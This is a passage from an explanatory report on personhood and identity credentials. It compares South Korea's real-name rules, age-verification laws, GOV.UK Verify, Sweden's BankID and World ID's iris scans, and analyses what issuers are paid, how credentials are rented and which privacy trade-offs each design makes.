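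The attackers used about 170,000 of the i-PINs on gaming sites. The government deleted all 750,000 and alerted the affected gaming companies so that they could close the accounts. The i-PIN remained in use, and by 2023 it required either a second password or a biometric check, such as a fingerprint, according to KISA's *아이핀 본인확인서비스 발급 · 이용 절차* (2023). Applicants still had to enter their registration numbers.

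Some people sold their own i-PINs. In the week after the attack, ETNews found posters near a Seoul railway station offering 100,000 won (about $90) per i-PIN and promising to buy in bulk. A reporter who called learned that the buyer would pay after receiving the username and password. Two years earlier, stolen personal records had sold for 6,000 won each. One advertiser is weak evidence of a market price, but the posters show that people were openly trading verified identities well before AI agents could use them.

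### Certificates that needed Internet Explorer

The certificate behind the 750,000 i-PINs came from another system the government promoted. Under a 1999 law, the state accredited a few CAs to issue certificates to individuals, who used them to sign bank transfers and payments. Signatures made with these certificates had privileged legal status, and for years financial regulators required them for online banking and larger purchases.

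Customers had to visit a bank to get their first certificate, which made a first certificate harder to obtain fraudulently than an i-PIN confirmed by phone. But Lee and Ahn note that customers could replace a certificate online. A thief with enough personal data could cancel someone's certificate and obtain a new one.

Browsers could not use the certificates without extra software, so banks and shops made customers install plug-ins. Most of the plug-ins relied on ActiveX, a Microsoft technology that worked only in Internet Explorer on Windows. People with other computers, and later with smartphones, often could not pay. Customers got used to installing whatever a website told them to, which attackers could exploit.

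Shops could not adopt a simpler method while regulations required the certificate, and the accredited CAs had little reason to improve a product that people had to use. Regulators relaxed the requirement in the mid-2010s, and a revised law ended the certificates' privileged status in December 2020.

A law on personhood credentials could make the same mistake by naming an approved product. It would be safer to require certain properties, such as unlinkability and one credential per person, and let any issuer whose credentials have them compete. The law would then allow issuers to replace an algorithm that turned out to be weak.

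### Age checks bring the documents back

South Korea abandoned its general rule, but many websites elsewhere now collect identity documents to check their users' ages. In October 2025 the chat service Discord said that attackers had broken into a customer-support contractor's systems and might have obtained photographs of about 70,000 users' identity documents. Users had sent these in to appeal decisions about their age. The appeals process had created its own risk, as Aadhaar's fallbacks did.

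Twenty-five US states, with more than 40% of the country's population, have passed laws that require age checks on sites with sexual content. In *Papers, Please*, Minocha, Sheridan and colleagues (2026) visited about 780,000 popular websites as if from Georgia and Texas, which have such laws, and New York, which did not. They found age-check or identity-check services on roughly 1,600 sites each in Georgia and Texas, and on 619 in New York. One company, Yoti, served more than 60% of these sites in Georgia and Texas.

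This overstates how many separate businesses chose Yoti, since 915 of its 991 sites in Georgia appear to belong to two operators. But who chose Yoti makes little difference to users, because a single breach or policy change at Yoti could still affect visitors to most of these sites.

Yoti often asks for a photograph of the user's face, an identity document or card details, and collects technical data that could help recognise the user's device. Minocha and colleagues also found that it passes information to other companies that users are unlikely to notice. When a user proved their age with a payment card, the payment company Stripe could see which site they wanted to visit. According to Georgia Tech's *Papers, Please*, the researchers' own summary, Yoti says it has since fixed this.

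Many sites ignore the laws. The automated search found age checks on only about 14% of sites that label themselves as adult. The true share is probably higher, because researchers who examined 200 of these sites by hand found checks on 48, or 24%. Compliance also varies in Europe. *X-rated Compliance Theater* (2026) found checks on 69 of 154 adult sites when visited from the UK, but on only four when visited from Italy. As in South Korea, people who dislike the checks can go to sites that don't have them.

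In 2025 the US Supreme Court upheld the Texas law 6–3. The majority called age checks a modest burden and reasoned that verification companies have "every incentive to assure users of their privacy". The Korean judges, who had seen the SK Communications breach a year before ruling, were more sceptical about stored identity data.

Eighteen of the 25 US states with age verification laws forbid keeping personal data after the check, according to *Adequately Tailoring Age Verification Regulations* (Liu and Scheffler, 2026). This avoids one of South Korea's mistakes, but users cannot confirm that a company has deleted their documents, and many will not take the risk.

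Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring User Responses to Online Age Verification Mechanisms Through A Deceptive Experiment*, told 1,635 adults that they had to prove their age before watching clips from films with adult content. The researchers had built the verification service themselves, and it never sent them anyone's documents or photographs. They assigned each person a method at random:

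| Method | Completed the check |
|---|---|
| Ticking a box | 99% |
| Age estimate from an e-mail address | 86% |
| Age estimate from a face scan | 51% |
| Uploading an identity document | 23% |
| The same, with promises to use the data only for the check and then delete it | 27% |

The four-point difference between the last two rows was not statistically significant. People might accept more intrusion to reach a service they cared about than to watch a few film clips for a study. Still, the result suggests that an issuer's promise of privacy may persuade few people to join a personhood scheme if enrolment looks like another request for their documents.

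### China's network identity

China has kept real-name registration but is changing who holds the names. Its Cybersecurity Law, in force since 2017, requires many online services to verify their users' identities. *User Anonymity and Information Quality of Social Media* compared two Chinese investment forums that introduced verification at different times, and found that information quality improved on the one that verified its users. Identification can therefore improve some discussions, but people who share investment tips face different risks from people who criticise officials.

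People in China can also register for a national network identity through a government app, using an identity document and a face scan. The app was already running as a pilot before the system's rules took effect on 15 July 2025. The police ministry runs the system, which can confirm a person's identity to a service without handing over their name or identification number. Registration is officially voluntary.

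This would have reduced the harm from the SK Communications breach, since a thief who broke into a website would find far fewer names and numbers. It does not protect a user who fears the state, because the government can match each network identity to a person, and one system can now handle checks that used to be spread over many companies. A breach of that system could also expose more people than a breach at any one website.

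### What anonymity would have prevented

If South Korea had instead required commenters to hold a credential like Alice's, the thieves who broke into SK Communications would have found a pseudonym for each account rather than a registration number, along with any e-mail addresses and phone numbers the sites still chose to collect. The sites would have had no identity records to give investigators, and the credit agencies would not have handled a request each time someone joined a site. An age check that sent only a yes or no, as the EU's design is meant to do, would leave a company like Discord with no identity documents for thieves to steal, if appeals worked the same way.

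Alice would not be completely anonymous, though, because her credential does not hide her internet address. The Korean judges considered the real-name rule unnecessary partly because police could trace people through their internet addresses. Such tracing would preserve some of the accountability that supporters of the rule wanted, but a government could also use it to find a critic.

The rule's other harms had little to do with names. Foreigners without a registration number could not comment, just as a tax office that enrols only people with a tax number would exclude everyone without one. Commenters could still leave for foreign sites that did not require identification.

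False credentials would be harder to clean up. In 2015 the Korean government could tell gaming companies where the attackers had used the false i-PINs. Alice's tax office could not tell the forum where false credentials had been used, so the forum would have to ask every account holder for new proof.

Anonymity might also make credentials cheaper to buy. Someone who sold an i-PIN risked prosecution, and anything the buyer did with it was traceable to the seller. If Alice sold the use of her anonymous credential, she might lose access to some sites, but nobody could trace the buyer's fraud to her through it, so she might accept less than the 100,000 won on the Seoul posters.

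Finally, a government could undo the anonymity without changing the proofs that the forum sees. If a new law made Alice's phone reveal her secret number to the tax office at enrolment, the office could recognise her at every site. Only someone who inspected the phone's software or the enrolment process would notice that the government could identify commenters, as it could under South Korea's real-name rule.

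## GOV.UK Verify and the market for identity providers

South Korea made websites keep records of who their users were. Britain tried the opposite with GOV.UK Verify, a login for public services that opened for trials in 2014. The government paid private companies to check people's identities, and a central hub kept those companies from seeing which services people used. But few people signed up and few departments used it, and the government closed Verify in 2023. Nearly every working-age adult in Sweden has a BankID, which banks issue to their own customers without such a hub.

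### How Verify worked

Britain has no national identity card, so the Government Digital Service (GDS), part of the Cabinet Office, bought identity checks from companies. A person signed up as follows:

1. Someone who wanted to claim a tax refund, for instance, started on the tax department's website, which sent them to the hub.
2. The hub showed a list of companies, such as Barclays, the Post Office and the credit-reference agency Experian, and the person picked one.
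3. The company checked the person's evidence and gave them a login.
4. The company sent the person's name, address and date of birth to the hub, which passed them to the tax department.
5. The department looked for a matching person in its own records.

The company and the department communicated only through the hub, so the company did not learn that the person was claiming a refund, and the department did not learn which company had done the check. The hub handled both pieces of information, so users had to trust GDS not to record them. Alice's personhood credential needs no hub because her phone creates the proof.

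The National Audit Office's *Investigation into Verify* (2019) describes a standard check with five parts. The company usually needed two pieces of evidence, such as a passport and a bank account, and had to confirm they were genuine. It then made sure they belonged to the applicant, for example with questions only the right person could answer. It also looked for signs of fraud, and for at least 180 days of activity such as card use or loan repayments.

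### Targets and results

| Measure | Plan | Result |
|---|---|---|
| People signed up | 25 million by 2020 | 3.6 million by February 2019 |
| Public services connected | 46 by March 2018 | 17 by March 2018 |
| Applicants who passed the check | 90% | 48% in February 2019 |
| Income from departments, 2017–18 | £19 million | £1.3 million billed |
| Benefits, 2016–20 | £873 million | £217 million, by GDS's own later estimate |

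The 48% success rate overstates how well Verify worked, because it leaves out people who gave up before choosing a company and counts people who passed the check but still couldn't use the service they wanted. At the driver licensing agency, 38% of those who tried Verify in 2018 got an account, but 8.3% of these then couldn't be matched to the agency's records. Only about 35% of the people who tried therefore got through.

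Verify did worst with people claiming Universal Credit, Britain's main welfare payment. About 70% of claimants tried it and 38% of those succeeded, according to UK Parliament's *Accessing public services through the Government’s Verify digital system inquiry*. So about 27% of all claimants verified their identity this way, while the welfare department had planned for 90%. The department expected to spend about £40 million over ten years checking the others' identities by hand.

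By September 2018 Verify and its predecessor had cost at least £154 million, or about £53 for each of the 2.9 million people who had signed up. The government replied, as quoted in the BBC's *Verify*, that such difficulties are to be expected "at the forefront of new technology". This is a weak excuse for the forecasts, since GDS later said that of the 46 services it had counted on, 18 had not yet gone digital, 14 no longer needed an online identity check and six had closed.

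In July 2018 the government's project reviewers recommended closing Verify as soon as Universal Credit could manage without it. That October the Cabinet Office announced that funding would end in March 2020 and the companies would then run Verify themselves. According to UK Parliament's *Digital ID*, Parliament's Public Accounts Committee found in 2019 that Verify was failing its users and had missed all its original performance targets. The companies never took it over. The government extended the funding during the pandemic and replaced Verify with GOV.UK One Login, which it runs itself.

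### Why no market formed

GDS expected a market in which more users would attract more services and prices would fall as volumes rose. But it never required departments to take part. The tax department, HMRC, already had its own login, Government Gateway, and kept it partly because Verify could not handle businesses or accountants acting for clients. Only about 4% of HMRC's customers used Verify. The farm payments agency tried to rely on Verify, but farmers found it so difficult that the agency went back to its old registration process.

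Someone who signed up could therefore use the account for only a few things, most of which people do once a year or less. At least 11 of the 19 services connected by February 2019 also offered another way to access them.

The companies had one customer, the government. It paid them about £22 for each new person they verified to the standard level, plus a yearly fee while the account stayed active. GDS planned to recover the money by charging each department £1.20 a year per user. At that rate, recovering the cost of the initial check would take 18 years for someone who used only one department's services. Six departments and agencies did not pay these subsidised bills, which came to £2 million, and the Cabinet Office had sent one agency's invoices to the wrong address.

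GDS hoped that shops and banks would accept Verify accounts too, but that demand never appeared. Most of the identity providers told the auditors that they would pay to use the government's service for checking passports and driving licences in their other work. They evidently had private customers who wanted documents checked but did not need a Verify login.

In October 2018 GDS cut the price it paid identity providers, and two of the seven, Royal Mail and GBG, left. Their roughly 380,000 users could not transfer their accounts to another company. The government would have to pay for a second check on any user who signed up again elsewhere.

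The evidence rules also limited how many people could join. Someone with no passport, driving licence or credit history had little evidence to offer, and poor people are more likely to lack all three. The audit does not break down the failures by cause, but missing evidence probably explains many of the failures among Universal Credit claimants. The state already had these people's benefit and tax records, but the companies were not allowed to check them. Giving the companies access would have helped claimants pass, but it would also have let credit agencies query welfare records.

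In 2017 GDS tried to attract more users by offering a lower-level check, which confirmed only that the same person was returning. The project reviewers found that the change neither increased user numbers nor cut costs.

### Why Swedish banks issue BankID

Ten Swedish banks issue BankID through a company whose customers include most of the large banks. A bank has to check who its customers are anyway, and it loses money if it lets the wrong person into an account. A reliable way to recognise customers online also lets it serve them without a branch. Each bank that issued BankID also accepted it, so the credential was useful from the first day even if no other site took it.

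Other uses followed, including online tax returns and payments between friends. Banking and finance are still the largest uses, and the public sector accounts for less than 10% of transactions, according to Biometric Update's *Can BankID spread its footprint outside of the Nordics*. The banks would still have reason to issue BankID if the Swedish state stopped paying for it.

| Year | Users | Times used |
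|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 7.6 million | 4.1 billion |
| 2021 | 8.2 million | 6.3 billion |
| 2023 | 8.5 million | 7.1 billion |

BankID says people used it 7.9 billion times in 2025 (Realtid, *Fiasko hotar statens utmanare till Bank-id*, 2026). It also says it now has more than 8.7 million users and works with about 7,500 services (Biometric Update, *Sweden to launch government eID in December 2026*). The same article gives BankID's own "penetration rate" as 99.7%, which can't refer to all of Sweden's 10.6 million people. The rate probably covers only residents aged 18 to 67, as BankID's earlier rates did.

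The average user therefore uses BankID about 900 times a year, so even a tiny fee per use adds up. Public bodies that buy logins through the state's shared system pay 0.12 kronor (about one US cent) for each, of which the issuer gets 0.08 kronor, according to *Synpunkter på föreslagen avgiftsändring inom auktorisationssystemen* (2026), the social insurance agency Försäkringskassan's response to a proposed price rise. Verify's £22 was worth about 250 kronor in 2018, which an issuer would need 3,125 logins to earn at that rate. That would take three and a half years with an average BankID user and more than 300 years with somebody who logs in ten times a year.

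Private companies negotiate their own prices, usually also per use, and holders generally pay nothing. The contract forbids what BankID's *Low thresholds and safe steps* calls "ID switching". A site may not check a new customer with BankID once and then give them a password, or use BankID to confirm who is behind another kind of login. BankID defends the ban by saying that the sites' fees pay for the infrastructure. The argument is fair, but the ban also makes it harder for a competitor to start, because a new personhood issuer could not simply enrol people by asking them to log in with BankID.

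### The cost of relying on the banks

Anyone who wants BankID needs a Swedish personal identity number and an account at one of the ten banks. *Payments Report 2026* (2026), from Sweden's central bank, the Riksbank, lists new arrivals, people with intellectual disabilities and people without a Swedish bank account among those who struggle to get BankID. A survey cited in Regeringen's *En statlig e-legitimation* (2026), the government's bill for a state e-ID, found that just under 30% of people aged 76 or older did not use BankID on a phone in 2025, down from 50% in 2021. About 5% of the population had no e-ID.

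The bill also warns that society depends on what is in effect a single provider. If an attacker knocked BankID offline by flooding it with traffic, most people would have no other way to log in, and many sites would have no other way to recognise them. Having ten issuers does little to reduce this risk because they all rely on the same system. Competing e-IDs exist, but in practice only the tax agency accepts the one on its identity card.

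Using BankID also creates a record. Realtid mentions an appeal court ruling that stopped the Swedish tax agency from obtaining the locations and internet addresses recorded when customers of two banks used BankID. The agency could seek this data only because the banks had it. Verify's hub would at least have kept identity providers from knowing which services people visited.

Careful enrolment has not kept criminals out either. In a 2023 report quoted in the bill, Swedish authorities call e-IDs a door-opener for organised crime. Someone who controls many e-IDs and the bank accounts linked to them can commit fraud in one person's name and move the proceeds through other people's accounts.

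### Two governments try again

Sweden launched its own e-ID, SverigeID, on 1 December 2026. Citizens and registered foreign residents can apply from the year they turn nine, and they don't need a bank account. They must visit a police office, buy a new identity card for 500 kronor, and then activate the e-ID in an app. The visit makes enrolment more secure than BankID's, and SverigeID is the only Swedish e-ID at the highest official level of assurance. Non-citizens who live abroad or work in Sweden temporarily without being registered there still can't get one.

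So far, few services accept SverigeID, which was also Verify's problem. At launch it worked only on the police's own portal, according to *Sweden Adds a State Digital ID* (Teige, 2026). Realtid reports that 183 public bodies have signed up to the shared system, but the agency in charge does not know how many are ready to accept SverigeID. Private companies cannot connect yet, and no general rule requires banks to accept it. Banks have not accepted the tax agency's identity card in the 17 years since it was introduced.

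Unlike Britain, Sweden made the shared system compulsory for most state agencies. But the tax agency, the social insurance agency and the transport administration have all asked for exemptions. The tax agency, Skatteverket, argues in *Undantag från obligatorisk anslutning till auktorisationssystemet* (2026) that the system doesn't cover everyone who needs to log in, and that the agency must control such a basic function itself in a crisis. HMRC, too, had kept its own login partly because Verify didn't cover all its users. Skatteverket objects to the shared system rather than to SverigeID. It says it could connect SverigeID through its own system in a couple of weeks, while connecting it through the shared one would take two years.

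It is far too early to call SverigeID a failure. Even a rarely used e-ID could be a useful backup if BankID went down, but only if the important services had already connected to it.

In September 2025 the British government announced a new national digital ID, with a target of launching by 2029. The state will issue it instead of relying on competing companies, as Verify did. In January 2026 the government dropped its plan to make the ID mandatory for proving the right to work, so it will be one of several ways to do so. This keeps the choice that Verify's users had and avoids shutting out people who can't enrol. But the government can no longer rely on compulsion to bring in users, so the ID will have to be useful enough for people to want it.

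### What makes careful checking pay

An issuer has to earn enough over the life of a credential to cover the cost of enrolment. Verify did not earn enough without a subsidy, but BankID does because people use it so often. A profitable issuer can still be careless, because it has a financial reason to take care only if false credentials cost it more than the extra checking.

Suppose a quick check costs £5 and lets through 20 false applicants in every 1,000 applications, while a careful one costs £15 and lets through two. Careful checking costs an extra £10,000 and stops 18 false credentials:

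£10,000 ÷ 18 = about £556 for each false credential prevented

Suppose thorough checks cost £10,000 more than quick ones and prevent 18 false credentials. A bank that would lose £2,000 on each account opened under a false name would save £36,000, so it gains by paying for the thorough checks. A company that only has to refund a £22 fee for each false credential would save £396, so it will choose the quick checks unless a contract requires more or it worries about its reputation.

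Somebody also has to discover the false credentials. A bank soon notices missing money, but a false personhood credential may never be noticed because it doesn't name anyone. If auditors check one credential in 100, the fine for each false one they find has to be about £55,600 to have the same effect.

A fine that large would hurt honest applicants. Each false approval would cost the company an expected £556, and each approval earns it £22. The company would therefore make more money by refusing any application with more than a 4% chance of being false (22 ÷ 556), even though 96 out of 100 people at that threshold are genuine. The people refused would mostly be those with thin records, whom Verify already failed.

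The state could instead pay the same fee for every completed check, whether or not the applicant passes. This removes the reward for approving people too easily, but a company fined only for false approvals would then refuse every doubtful case. To discourage this, someone else would need to check refused applicants again, and the company would pay for the second check if its refusal was wrong.

The choice of payer also affects what issuers do:

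| Who pays | What it encourages | Who may lose out |
|---|---|---|
| The holder, for each credential | Quick approval of anyone who can pay | People who can't afford the fee |
| The relying party, for each use | Wide acceptance and frequent checks, but also bans on one-off checks | Free sites, and holders if the issuer records each use |
| The state, for each sign-up | Choosing easy applicants and overlooking duplicates | People with thin records, and taxpayers |

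Website owners who pay certificate authorities have reason to prefer an easy check, just as people who pay for their own ID do. The Swedish police make no profit from SverigeID, so its 500-kronor fee mainly deters people who are poor or already have BankID. An issuer that pays people to enrol, as World ID has done, gives them a reason to try to enrol twice.

### Paying for a check that happens once

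A personhood credential will probably earn money more like Verify did than like BankID does. Alice's forum needs proof that she is a person when she opens an account, and perhaps again before something risky, but not each time she reads a post. If she opens 20 accounts a year and each site pays her issuer 0.08 kronor, the issuer earns 1.6 kronor a year from her. At that rate, it would take the issuer 156 years to recover an enrolment cost of 250 kronor.

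To recover the cost in five years, the issuer would have to charge 2.5 kronor per account. A shop might pay that to keep out fraudsters. A free forum with 100,000 new members a year would owe 250,000 kronor, and might decide to put up with some bots instead. The issuer could also require fresh proof at every login, as BankID's contract does, but this would burden users just to collect more fees.

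Charging per use also conflicts with privacy, because the issuer has to know how many times each site used its credentials without learning who used them. Blind tokens make this possible because the forum can return the ones it receives to the tax office, which checks its signatures and bills the forum for the total. The office learns how many people joined the forum, but it can't tell that Alice was one of them. With site-specific pseudonyms there is no token to return, so the office would have to rely on the forum's own count, and the forum would save money by underreporting.

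An organisation that already checks people for its own purposes, such as a bank or tax office, could add a personhood credential to an existing enrolment for a small part of the 250 kronor. It would still need to check with other issuers whether the person already has one, since someone with accounts at three banks could otherwise collect three credentials. If banks were the only issuers, people whom no bank accepts would have no credential, so the state would have to pay for their checks separately. Those checks would cost more than average, because the people who need them have the fewest records.

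## World ID: paying people to prove they are unique

World ID, a private personhood credential, attracted users by paying them. Tools for Humanity, a company co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, launched it in 2023 as Worldcoin. The company gave WLD, a cryptocurrency, to people who let a machine scan their eyes. An undated counter on the company's website shows 18,038,855 unique people and about 932 million tokens distributed, an average of about 52 per person.

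Growth seems to have slowed. Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* reported a total of 17.9 million people in April 2026, only about 1.1 million of them in North America.

### From the Orb to a proof on the phone

The scanner, called the Orb, is about the size of a football. Enrolment works roughly as follows:

1. The Orb photographs the person's face and irises.
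2. Software turns the iris pattern into an iris code, a string of bits that a computer can compare with others.
3. The person's phone receives a signed copy of the Orb's images.
4. World splits the iris code into three pieces and stores them separately.
5. The operators who hold the pieces compare the new code with everyone already enrolled. If nobody matches, World adds a public key from the person's phone to a public list.

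When a site asks for verification, the phone uses a zero-knowledge proof to show that it holds the private key for an entry on the list, without revealing which entry.

A small example shows how operators can compare codes that none of them can read. Suppose Alice's code is the number 5, and all calculations keep only the remainder after division by 17. Her code is the starting point of a line. The software picks a random step, 3, and gives each of the three operators one of the next three points, 8, 11 and 14. An operator who sees only the 8 learns nothing about Alice's code, because every possible starting point has a step that leads to 8. Two operators who combine their points can work out the step and then her code.

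Bob's code is 4 and his random step is 6, so the operators receive 10, 16 and 5. Each operator subtracts Bob's piece from Alice's, leaving 15, 12 and 9. These points lie on a line that starts at 1, the difference between the two codes. A difference of zero would mean Alice and Bob were the same person. Two scans of one eye are never identical, so the real system counts differing bits and tests whether the count is below a threshold.

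*BioBind* points out that World's published protocol assumes that most of the operators are honest and that all of them run the program correctly. If two of the three pooled their pieces, they could rebuild the iris codes.

### What outsiders can check

World's chief product officer, Tiago Sada, says that "everything is open source and auditable" in *Banking on World's 'proof of humanity'* (Nusca, 2026). Publishing the code lets experts find mistakes in the design, but it does not prove that the Orbs and servers run that code.

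| Claim | What outsiders can examine | What they have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| World has enrolled 18 million unique people | The number of keys on the public list | That each key belongs to a different, real person |
| Nobody can read the iris codes | The design of the protocol | That the operators do not pool their pieces and nobody keeps a whole copy |
| Orb images stay with the user | The published code | That the Orb deletes its own copies |
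| Sites cannot identify a user | The design of the proofs | That the user's app follows the design |

The uniqueness claim matters most to a site. *BioBind* found no way in the published sources for outsiders to confirm that the operators saved a new person's record after checking it. If they failed to save it, that person could enrol again. The sources also don't establish what happens if somebody enrols at two Orbs at the same time. Both checks could correctly find no match, and the person would get two credentials unless the system checked again before issuing them.

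World could also add keys for people who do not exist, as an intruder at Alice's tax office could, though there is no evidence that it has. But a company that sells proof of uniqueness gains from a higher count, so an outside audit of a random sample of enrolments would be more reliable than the counter on its website.

### New keys and weaker checks

World released version 4.0 of the protocol in April 2026. Earlier credentials depended on the device a person used to enrol. Mobile ID World's *World Ships World ID 4.0 App With Zoom, DocuSign Integrations* reports that each person now has an account that works on several devices and lets them replace lost or stolen keys. Sites receive a one-time code instead of a persistent identifier. According to Coinlive, the account is a record in a public registry, and an optional recovery agent can help people who lose their keys.

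Keeping the same account while changing its keys solves a problem that Estonia's card renewals raised for Alice, whose pseudonyms would change if she had to replace her secret number. A flawed phone chip then does not force anyone to enrol again. But whoever controls recovery can take over an account. Support for several devices could also make renting accounts easier, because an owner could authorise a stranger's device without giving up their own.

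World also lets people verify themselves without an Orb, using either a selfie or a government identity document. Each site chooses the level it requires. According to EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries* (2026), only an Orb scan earns the label "Proof of Human". Faces are too similar to pick out one person among millions, as the Aadhaar calculation showed, so a forum that accepts selfies to gain members should expect far more duplicates than one that requires an Orb scan.

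### From tokens to fees

In June 2026 Tools for Humanity announced layoffs and a plan to charge the apps that request proofs, while keeping World ID free for users. Biometric Update's *World shifts from crypto identity experiment to enterprise proof-of-humanity* reports that the company will concentrate on the United States, Britain, Germany, Japan and South Korea, and reduce its presence in most other markets. The company also plans to make the Orb self-service.

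World's main product for employers is a badge for Zoom video calls, which went on general sale in October. The system compares the Orb's photograph, a live selfie and frames from the call. If all three match, everyone on the call sees a badge next to the person's video. Torpey (2026), in *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes Before Your Next*, reports that one check keeps the badge active for 24 hours by default, and that employers can extend this to 30 days. In advertising the badge, World cites the engineering firm Arup, where an employee transferred $25.6 million after a call on which everyone else was a deepfake. But a 30-day badge shows only that somebody passed the check within the past month, and a thief who takes over the account may be able to use the badge too.

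World also launched a set of products for banks, but named no bank as a customer. The early partners for the Zoom badge include Pantera Capital and Bain Capital, but Pantera and Bain's crypto arm have both bought WLD, so their interest is weak evidence of demand from ordinary businesses. The token has lost about 95% of its peak value, so it is no longer much of a reward for enrolling.

Unlike GOV.UK Verify's flat payments, fees should give World a reason to care whether sites find its credentials reliable. But they also leave a conflict of interest. Torpey notes that Altman's other company, OpenAI, makes tools for producing fake video, which increases the demand for World's checks.

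### What payment did in Kenya

Kenya was one of World's most successful markets. CIPIT's *Kenya High Court's Worldcoin Determination* reports that more than 350,000 people registered within a week of the launch there. Each received 25 tokens, worth about 7,000 shillings or $45.

The people who ran the Orbs also earned money for everyone they enrolled. World first paid operators in a cryptocurrency tied to the dollar and later in WLD, according to Blockworks. An operator on commission has little reason to slow down and explain what happens to an iris scan. Government investigators found that some staff had installed the app on people's phones and accepted the terms for them.

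The High Court of Kenya ruled in May 2025 that World had collected the data unlawfully. According to the judgment (Kenya Law, 2025), the consent was not free, specific or informed. One form covered several purposes, including training AI models on iris images. World had also kept collecting data after the data protection commissioner told it to stop, and had not adequately assessed the risks.

World replied that participation was voluntary and informed, and that it had submitted and updated a risk assessment. It had earlier told the commissioner that Orb operators did not process personal data because they had no access to it. The court gave World seven days to delete the data and banned further collection that lacked a proper assessment or relied on token payments. The commissioner supervised the deletion, and Katiba Institute, which brought the case, has since welcomed it.

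Deleting biometric data protects the people who were scanned, but it creates a problem for any system meant to issue only one credential per person. Without an old iris code to compare, World cannot tell whether a Kenyan at an Orb has enrolled before. Unless World cancels the old credentials when it deletes the data, each of those people could obtain a second one.

### Brazil's objection to paying for consent

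In January 2025, Brazil's data protection authority, ANPD, banned payment for iris scans but not the scans themselves. Its directors argued that money was often the main or only reason people agreed, and that those in urgent need were least able to refuse. World had placed many of its Orbs in poor areas. The authority was particularly concerned because a scan is hard to undo, and many people did not seem to know they were joining a global identity system.

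World tried three times to change the outcome:

- It appealed against the order, and the board rejected the appeal in February.
- In March it proposed to separate payment from the scan, and to justify the processing as fraud prevention instead of relying on consent, according to ANPD. The board refused again.
- In May it offered to stop paying people for their own scans. Users would instead earn WLD when friends they had invited enrolled.

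The authority's technical staff thought the referral plan complied with the order because nobody would be paid for their own scan. Sabbat (2025) disagreed in *Voto nº 19/2025/DIR-AS/CD*, arguing that each payment would still depend on somebody's biometric data, so the plan changed only the form of the incentive. He acknowledged that the plan resembled referral programmes in transport and financial services, but pointed out that customers there get a useful service, while here the deal was for the biometric data itself.

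Sabbat has the better argument, because a scan would still give people the chance to earn money, and every user would become a recruiter on commission, much like the Orb operators in Kenya. On 6 August 2025, the board upheld the ban, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Brazil*. The decision left the wider investigation open, and World could still offer scans without paying people for them.

The objection applies more to iris scans than to unpleasant jobs, because people can quit a job but have the same irises for life. Still, a ban on payment leaves the poorest without $45 they wanted. The Philippines reached a similar conclusion in October 2025, when it ordered a halt because token rewards amounted to "undue influence". Biometric Update reports that World planned to appeal. Hong Kong's privacy commissioner had ordered the scans to stop in 2024 for a different reason, finding the collection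 of face and iris images excessive.

### Spain, Bavaria and the meaning of anonymous

Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, suspended World's scans in March 2024. According to Letslaw, the AEPD had found that World gave people too little information, collected data from minors and did not let users withdraw consent. The Audiencia Nacional (2024), a Spanish court, refused World's request to lift the suspension, ruling that data protection outweighed the company's mainly economic interest. World then promised not to resume scanning before the end of the year or a final decision from Bavaria, where it has its European headquarters.

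The Bavarian authority, BayLDA (2024), announced that decision on 19 December 2024. ID Tech reports that it required World to set up a proper deletion procedure, obtain explicit consent for certain uses of data and erase iris codes it had collected in 2023 without a sufficient legal basis.

World appealed. It said the order concerned old practices and that it no longer held the codes, which it had split into pieces that could not be traced to any person. It also complained that EU law lacks a clear definition of anonymous data, according to DL News. No court ruling on the appeal has been reported.

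The dispute is over whether the separate pieces still count as personal data. World is right that splitting a code protects it from a thief who breaks into one operator's database. But the system has to recognise Alice if she comes back to an Orb, so the pieces must still contain enough information to single her out. A new scan that can match her record could in principle also be used to find and delete it. Letting people delete their records would reopen the loophole in Kenya, unless World also cancelled their credentials.

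Spain has not fined World, but scans there have not resumed as planned. On 13 February 2026, days before a relaunch in Barcelona, the Spanish data protection authority (AEPD) warned that the new operation could also break EU law. PPC Land stresses that the warning was a precaution, not a finding of a violation. The company postponed the relaunch, according to MLex's *'Tools for Humanity' Spanish relaunch postponed due to privacy concerns, DPA says* (2026). According to the text of the warning (AEPD, 2026), the German subsidiary of Tools for Humanity has become solely responsible for data from Orbs in Spain since the first suspension, so users and regulators at least know whom to hold to account.

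### Idena's puppeteers

Payment also attracts people who have no use for the credential and so have little to lose by giving it to somebody else. In May 2023 CoinDesk reported a black market for World ID accounts in China, although sellers' offers do not show how many accounts were sold.

Idena, a cryptocurrency network launched in 2019, is the best-studied example of such a market. It used a timed test instead of biometrics. Everyone had to log in at the same time and solve picture puzzles within a couple of minutes, so that one person could not take the test twice. Each account that passed earned coins, and its owner had to pass again at the next session to keep the account.

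In *Compressed to 0*, Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman (2024) traced how a few operators, whom they call puppeteers, gained control of a large share of the accounts. The puppeteers recruited real people to solve the puzzles, controlled the accounts, collected the coins and paid each person part of the proceeds. Each account had a real person behind it, as the test required. But the network was meant to give each person an equal say, and the puppeteers could speak for everyone they had recruited.

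Idena paid each account directly, so a puppeteer knew in advance what it was worth. A credential that pays nothing is less tempting to puppeteers, but World also planned to give most of its tokens to new and existing users, so a verified account could keep earning after enrolment.

### The price of renting a crowd

Someone who wants to control M identities has to rent M credentials. If v is what each identity earns, r is its rent and c is the cost of running its accounts, then:

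profit = M × (v − r − c)

If one rented identity is profitable, a thousand will be too, at least until the operator runs out of cheap credentials. The scheme therefore deters only uses worth less than r + c per identity.

Suppose an operator rents an identity for $3 a month, pays a person $10 a month to write its posts, and earns $8 a month from it. The operator loses $5 a month on each identity and gives up. If an AI agent can write the posts for 20 cents a month, the operator makes $4.80 on each identity, or $4,800 a month on a thousand. AI has almost eliminated the labour cost, so the rent is the only remaining deterrent.

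The price of renting identities does stop the crudest floods of fake comments. At $3 per identity, the 18 million bot comments on net neutrality in 2017 would have cost $54 million. But a property developer might be willing to pay $15,000 for 5,000 rented identities, which could swamp a local consultation that normally attracts 500 comments.

A site also cannot judge the risk by looking only at its own accounts. If a rented identity earns 50 cents a month at each of 20 sites, it brings in $10 a month, which covers the rent even though no single site has much worth stealing.

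Alice may be willing to rent out, for very little money, her place at every site she does not use. If she never uses dating sites, she loses nothing when one bans the pseudonym that a renter created with her credential. Unlinkability guarantees that the ban cannot affect her on the forum.

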